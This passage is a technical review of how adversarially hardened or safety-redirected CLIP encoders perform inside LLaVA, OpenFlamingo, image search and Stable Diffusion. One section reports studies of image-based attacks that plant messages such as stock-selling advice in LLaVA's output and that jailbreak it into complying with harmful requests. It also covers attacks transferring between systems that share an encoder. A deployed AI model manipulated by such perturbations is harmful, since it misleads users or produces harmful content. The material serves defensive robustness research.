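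A swap can lower performance in two ways. The altered encoder may have lost information, or it may present the same information in a form that the rest of the system can't read. Let $z$ be the original encoder's output, and suppose the connector multiplies it by a matrix $W$. If the altered encoder outputs $Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the language model receives $WAz$ and may fail badly even though no information is missing. Retraining could change the connector to $WA^{-1}$, which restores the original input:

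$$(WA^{-1})(Az) = Wz$$

If $A$ is not invertible, some information is lost and no connector can recover it. A test without retraining therefore measures both the lost information and the mismatch between encoder and connector, while retraining can repair only the mismatch. The language model can also mask damage by answering correctly without information from the image, for example that a banana is yellow.

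### Hardened encoders in vision-language models

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues put TeCoA and FARE encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without retraining either system. Both systems use CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, but they have different language models. The table shows results for captions of COCO photos and for VQAv2, a set of questions about photos. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches several human ones and can exceed 100. VQAv2 scores are accuracies in per cent. The attacks use a budget of 4/255 on 500 images per dataset.

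| Encoder and training budget | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, attacked | LLaVA VQAv2, clean | LLaVA VQAv2, attacked | OpenFlamingo captions, clean | OpenFlamingo captions, attacked | OpenFlamingo VQAv2, clean | OpenFlamingo VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 1.1 | 48.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 47.0 | 17.2 |
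| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 73.5 | 21.2 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 74.1 | 22.8 | 46.1 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 66.9 | 21.6 | 44.8 | 21.3 |

At a training budget of 2/255, FARE loses about a third as much performance as TeCoA on both LLaVA tasks and is slightly more robust, so most of TeCoA's loss is avoidable. FARE's protection is still only partial, since an attack lowers LLaVA's caption score by 60% even when FARE is trained at 4/255.

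FARE's guarantee about similarities covers the final embedding, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer, so the guarantee doesn't explain FARE's success here. FARE's training loss also covers only the vector that summarises the whole image. Schlarmann and colleagues tried adding the patch vectors to the loss and saw no improvement, so keeping the summary vector stable seems to keep the patch vectors stable enough in practice.

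### Classification scores as a predictor

The next table shows the percentage of the original encoder's clean score that each hardened encoder keeps. The four-task averages add Flickr30k captioning and TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the photo.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet | 13 other datasets | LLaVA, four tasks | OpenFlamingo, four tasks | LLaVA, VQAv2 | LLaVA, TextVQA |
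|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, 2/255 | 99 | 92 | 93 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 94 | 84 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 74 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 107 | 82 | 81 | 88 | 90 | 65 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 100 | 74 | 72 | 79 | 85 | 56 |

Ranking the encoders by accuracy on the 13 other datasets gives the same order as ranking them by performance in either vision-language model. For LLaVA, the shares agree to within two points. ImageNet accuracy is misleading because it puts both TeCoA encoders above both FARE encoders. A developer who can't test the whole system should therefore look at transfer to other datasets.

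The close match is probably partly luck, because the four-task average mixes CIDEr points with percentages. Four encoders from two methods are also too few to establish a general rule. The loss varies greatly by task. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, LLaVA keeps 85% of its VQAv2 score but only 56% of its TextVQA score. Reading a sign takes fine visual detail, and a language model can rarely guess the words on it. Replacing each photo with a blank image would show how much of the VQAv2 score comes from guessing.

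An encoder's robust accuracy in classification is a weaker predictor of its performance inside a larger system. Under a 4/255 attack, TeCoA trained at 2/255 scores 6.5 points higher than the matching FARE encoder in classification, but averages 1.1 points lower in LLaVA.

Hardening also makes LLaVA worse at telling which objects are in a photo. POPE tests this with yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is present, scored by F1, which penalises both false and missed "yes" answers. The score falls from 84.5 with CLIP to 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255 and to 72.2 with TeCoA trained at 4/255. If half of the objects are present, always answering "yes" would score 66.7, so the TeCoA encoder has lost more than two-thirds of CLIP's lead over that strategy. On science questions with pictures, the same encoder lowers accuracy only from 64.5% to 59.9%, perhaps because the language model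 already contains much of the science.

### Planted messages and jailbreaks

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make LLaVA output a particular message, using six texts, including advice to sell stocks, and 25 photos for each. At 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with CLIP, in three with FARE trained at 2/255, and in none with either encoder trained at 4/255. A developer who mainly fears planted messages can therefore use the smaller training budget, which lowers LLaVA's average score by about 7%.

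An attack on one system can also work on others that share its encoder. When OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both used CLIP, photos altered to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two systems have different language models. An attacker who can't inspect a system may therefore need only a copy of its public encoder. When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 instead, it scored 115.9 on the same photos.

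A low attack success rate can also mean that the encoder is damaged. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 16/255, where the attack succeeded 65% of the time with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. Yet under the 4/255 attack, captions scored 80.4 with FARE and 65.2 with TeCoA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output with TeCoA depends less on the image. An encoder that passed on no information would be immune to every attack, so the success rate means little without a measure of caption quality.

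Some harmful behaviour comes from the language model rather than the encoder, so hardening the encoder doesn't remove it. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests alongside images altered to make it comply. With perturbations of up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests using CLIP, 15 using FARE and 14 using TeCoA. With unaltered images, it still complied with 12 to 14 using any of the encoders. Hardening therefore removed most of the attack's effect, though Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better attack might do more damage.

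### Training the language model as well

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its image encoder, which they had trained on altered images from the start. One version used LLaVA's ordinary training. Two others used adversarial instruction tuning, which alters each image to make the system predict the wrong next word and then trains it to predict the right one. This step also updates the image encoder, at a twentieth of the main learning rate.

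The next table averages the same four tasks as before. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255.

| System | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 56.6 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary training | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 47.6 |
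| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

Most of the robustness is present before adversarial tuning. Tuning at 4/255 lowers the clean average by 1.5 points and adds about three points against each attack. Tuning at 8/255 lowers the clean average by almost nine points, adds about five against the stronger attack and slightly reduces robustness to the weaker one. When Wang and colleagues adversarially tuned a model with ordinary CLIP, it collapsed, so at least with this recipe, training the rest of the system could not make up for a fragile encoder.

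LLaVA's clean scores are slightly lower with ΔCLIP than with a CLIP encoder that takes images of the same size, at 45.1% instead of 46.1% on TextVQA and 75.9% instead of 76.6% on VQAv2. ΔCLIP appears to improve the scores in the table, but the CLIP encoder there takes smaller images, which makes text harder to read.

ΔCLIP's lead over FARE may also be partly due to retraining. TeCoA and FARE keep 73% and 85% of the original clean average here, almost exactly what they kept in Schlarmann and colleagues' test, so Wang and colleagues probably swapped them in without retraining. ΔCLIP, however, was paired with a language model trained on its output. Training LLaVA with FARE in the same way would show how much of FARE's loss comes from a mismatch with the language model that retraining can repair.

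### Redirected encoders

Yousaf and colleagues put SafeR-CLIP's image encoder into LLaVA and its text encoder into Stable Diffusion, again without retraining. LLaVA captioned real unsafe images, and a language model classified the captions as safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion generated images from 4,700 prompts from I2P, a set designed to produce unsafe pictures, and automatic detectors classified the results. The table shows the percentage of captions and images classified as unsafe.

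| Encoder | LLaVA, NudeNet | LLaVA, web links | LLaVA, SMID | Stable Diffusion, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 56.4 | 24.2 | 37.1 |
| CLIP, safe data only | 66.8 | 52.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.5 | 27.9 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 25.4 | 27.6 | 7.7 | 16.0 |

SafeR-CLIP cuts unsafe captions on NudeNet by 50 points, but a vague or wrong caption also counts as safe. On SMID, the control with no redirection accounts for 7.2 points of the 16.5-point drop in unsafe captions. Fine-tuning on safe photos may simply have made LLaVA worse at describing scenes of harm.

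The supplement reports a test on ordinary inputs with LLaVA-OneVision, a newer system, using a SigLIP encoder. SafeR-CLIP's training lowers the score from 81.8 to 78.0 on MMBench (general image understanding), from 43.2 to 41.3 on MMMU (college-level questions), and from 89.1 to 87.7 on POPE. The average drop is 2.4 points; the paper's figure of 3.6% is relative. Unsafe output on NudeNet falls from 19.6% to 9.4%.

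SigLIP's zero-shot classification accuracy fell by 7.2 points after the same training, which overstates the loss in this system. The language model may compensate for some of the damage, or the three benchmarks may depend less on the fine distinctions that redirection harms, such as those between flower species. Testing whether LLaVA-OneVision can still name flowers could help distinguish between these explanations.

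It is still unclear how much utility Stable Diffusion loses with an altered encoder. Yousaf and colleagues generated pictures from 1,644 ordinary prompts and measured how well each picture matched its prompt. SafeR-CLIP scored 0.234 and Safe-CLIP 0.231, but the comparison leaves out the original encoder. The two encoders differ by eight points in zero-shot classification, so zero-shot accuracy can be a poor guide to image generation. Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so any damage to that encoder has no effect.

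A developer who controls the whole generator may not need an altered encoder. Safety guidance steers the picture away from unsafe content during generation. With the original CLIP, its strong setting lowers the I2P score to 12.1, and replacing CLIP with SafeR-CLIP lowers the score only slightly further, to 12.0. The altered encoder is more useful where users could switch the guidance off.

### Hardened text encoders in search and image generation

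Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether LEAF makes image search more robust to typing errors. The attack changes one or two characters in a COCO caption to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence, without creating a new English word. Each score is the percentage of 1,000 queries for which the right photo ranks first. The hardened systems combine a LEAF text encoder with a FARE image encoder.

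| Encoder size | Clean, original | Clean, hardened | One character, original | One character, hardened | Two characters, original | Two characters, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 40.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 49.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 37.5 | 48.7 |

With ViT-L/14, hardening improves overall results if attackers have altered one character in more than about 5% of queries. With ViT-g/14, the threshold is about 52%, because the loss on unaltered queries is more than ten times as large. That loss may come from hardening the image encoder rather than the text encoder. Hardening the image encoder alone lowered ViT-g/14's ImageNet classification accuracy by 4.0 points, while hardening the text encoder alone lowered it by 1.5. A search test with only the text encoder hardened would settle this,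 and that version may be the better choice for a search engine that faces only altered text.

LEAF also works in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with two CLIP text encoders, and the generator does not need retraining. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that pictures match the original caption better with LEAF whenever the attack changes at least one character. In their examples with two changed characters, the original system produced an unrelated picture for two of five captions. With LEAF, all five pictures resembled the intended ones, though one showed the wrong number of objects. The attack used only the text encoder, so an attack that also used the generator's output might succeed more often.

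Hardening a text encoder can also make its input easier to reconstruct from the embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their embeddings and recovered 46.4% of the words with the hardened ViT-L/14, compared with 34.4% with the original. They present this as a gain in interpretability, but it could weaken users' privacy if a service stores their queries as embeddings.

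### Removing nudity and losing people

Image generators can also lose ordinary concepts that often appear alongside a deleted one. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing deletion methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the methods removed nudity, the model often failed to generate a person from the prompt "A person". Removing Van Gogh's style suppressed stars, and removing the tench, a freshwater fish, suppressed "freshwater".

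These losses affect concepts that often appear with the target, rather than concepts that resemble it, such as other kinds of turtle. For example, stars often appear in pictures made in Van Gogh's style. Retained data can easily miss such concepts. Kim and colleagues point out that existing methods often protect ImageNet class names or prompts written by a language model, which may not include the words that accompany the target.

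This evidence about altered encoders is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues describe such methods as fine-tuning the generator's noise predictions (the step-by-step estimates that turn random noise into a picture), which can leave CLIP unchanged. AdvUnlearn is probably the exception among the three methods, because it mainly modifies the text encoder. Even an unchanged encoder may contribute to the problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP gives co-occurring concepts overlapping embeddings, so changing the generator's response to one also changes its response to the other.

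The loss is measured on pictures generated from a prompt that names the concept to keep. CLIP compares each picture with that concept and with the names of 80 everyday objects, and the score is the share of pictures for which the right concept ranks first. The score correlates at 0.905 with human judgments of whether the concept is present. It detects losses that an average over ordinary prompts would understate, but it also counts a badly drawn person as missing.

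ReCARE uses CLIP to find words that match pictures of the target. It discards words that are too close to the target, such as "naked", or unrelated to it, and trains the generator to keep its original response to the rest. In its developers' human evaluation, ReCARE preserves people, stars and freshwater much better than the other methods. But "person" is one of the words it protects, so this result has the same weakness as a score on a retain set.
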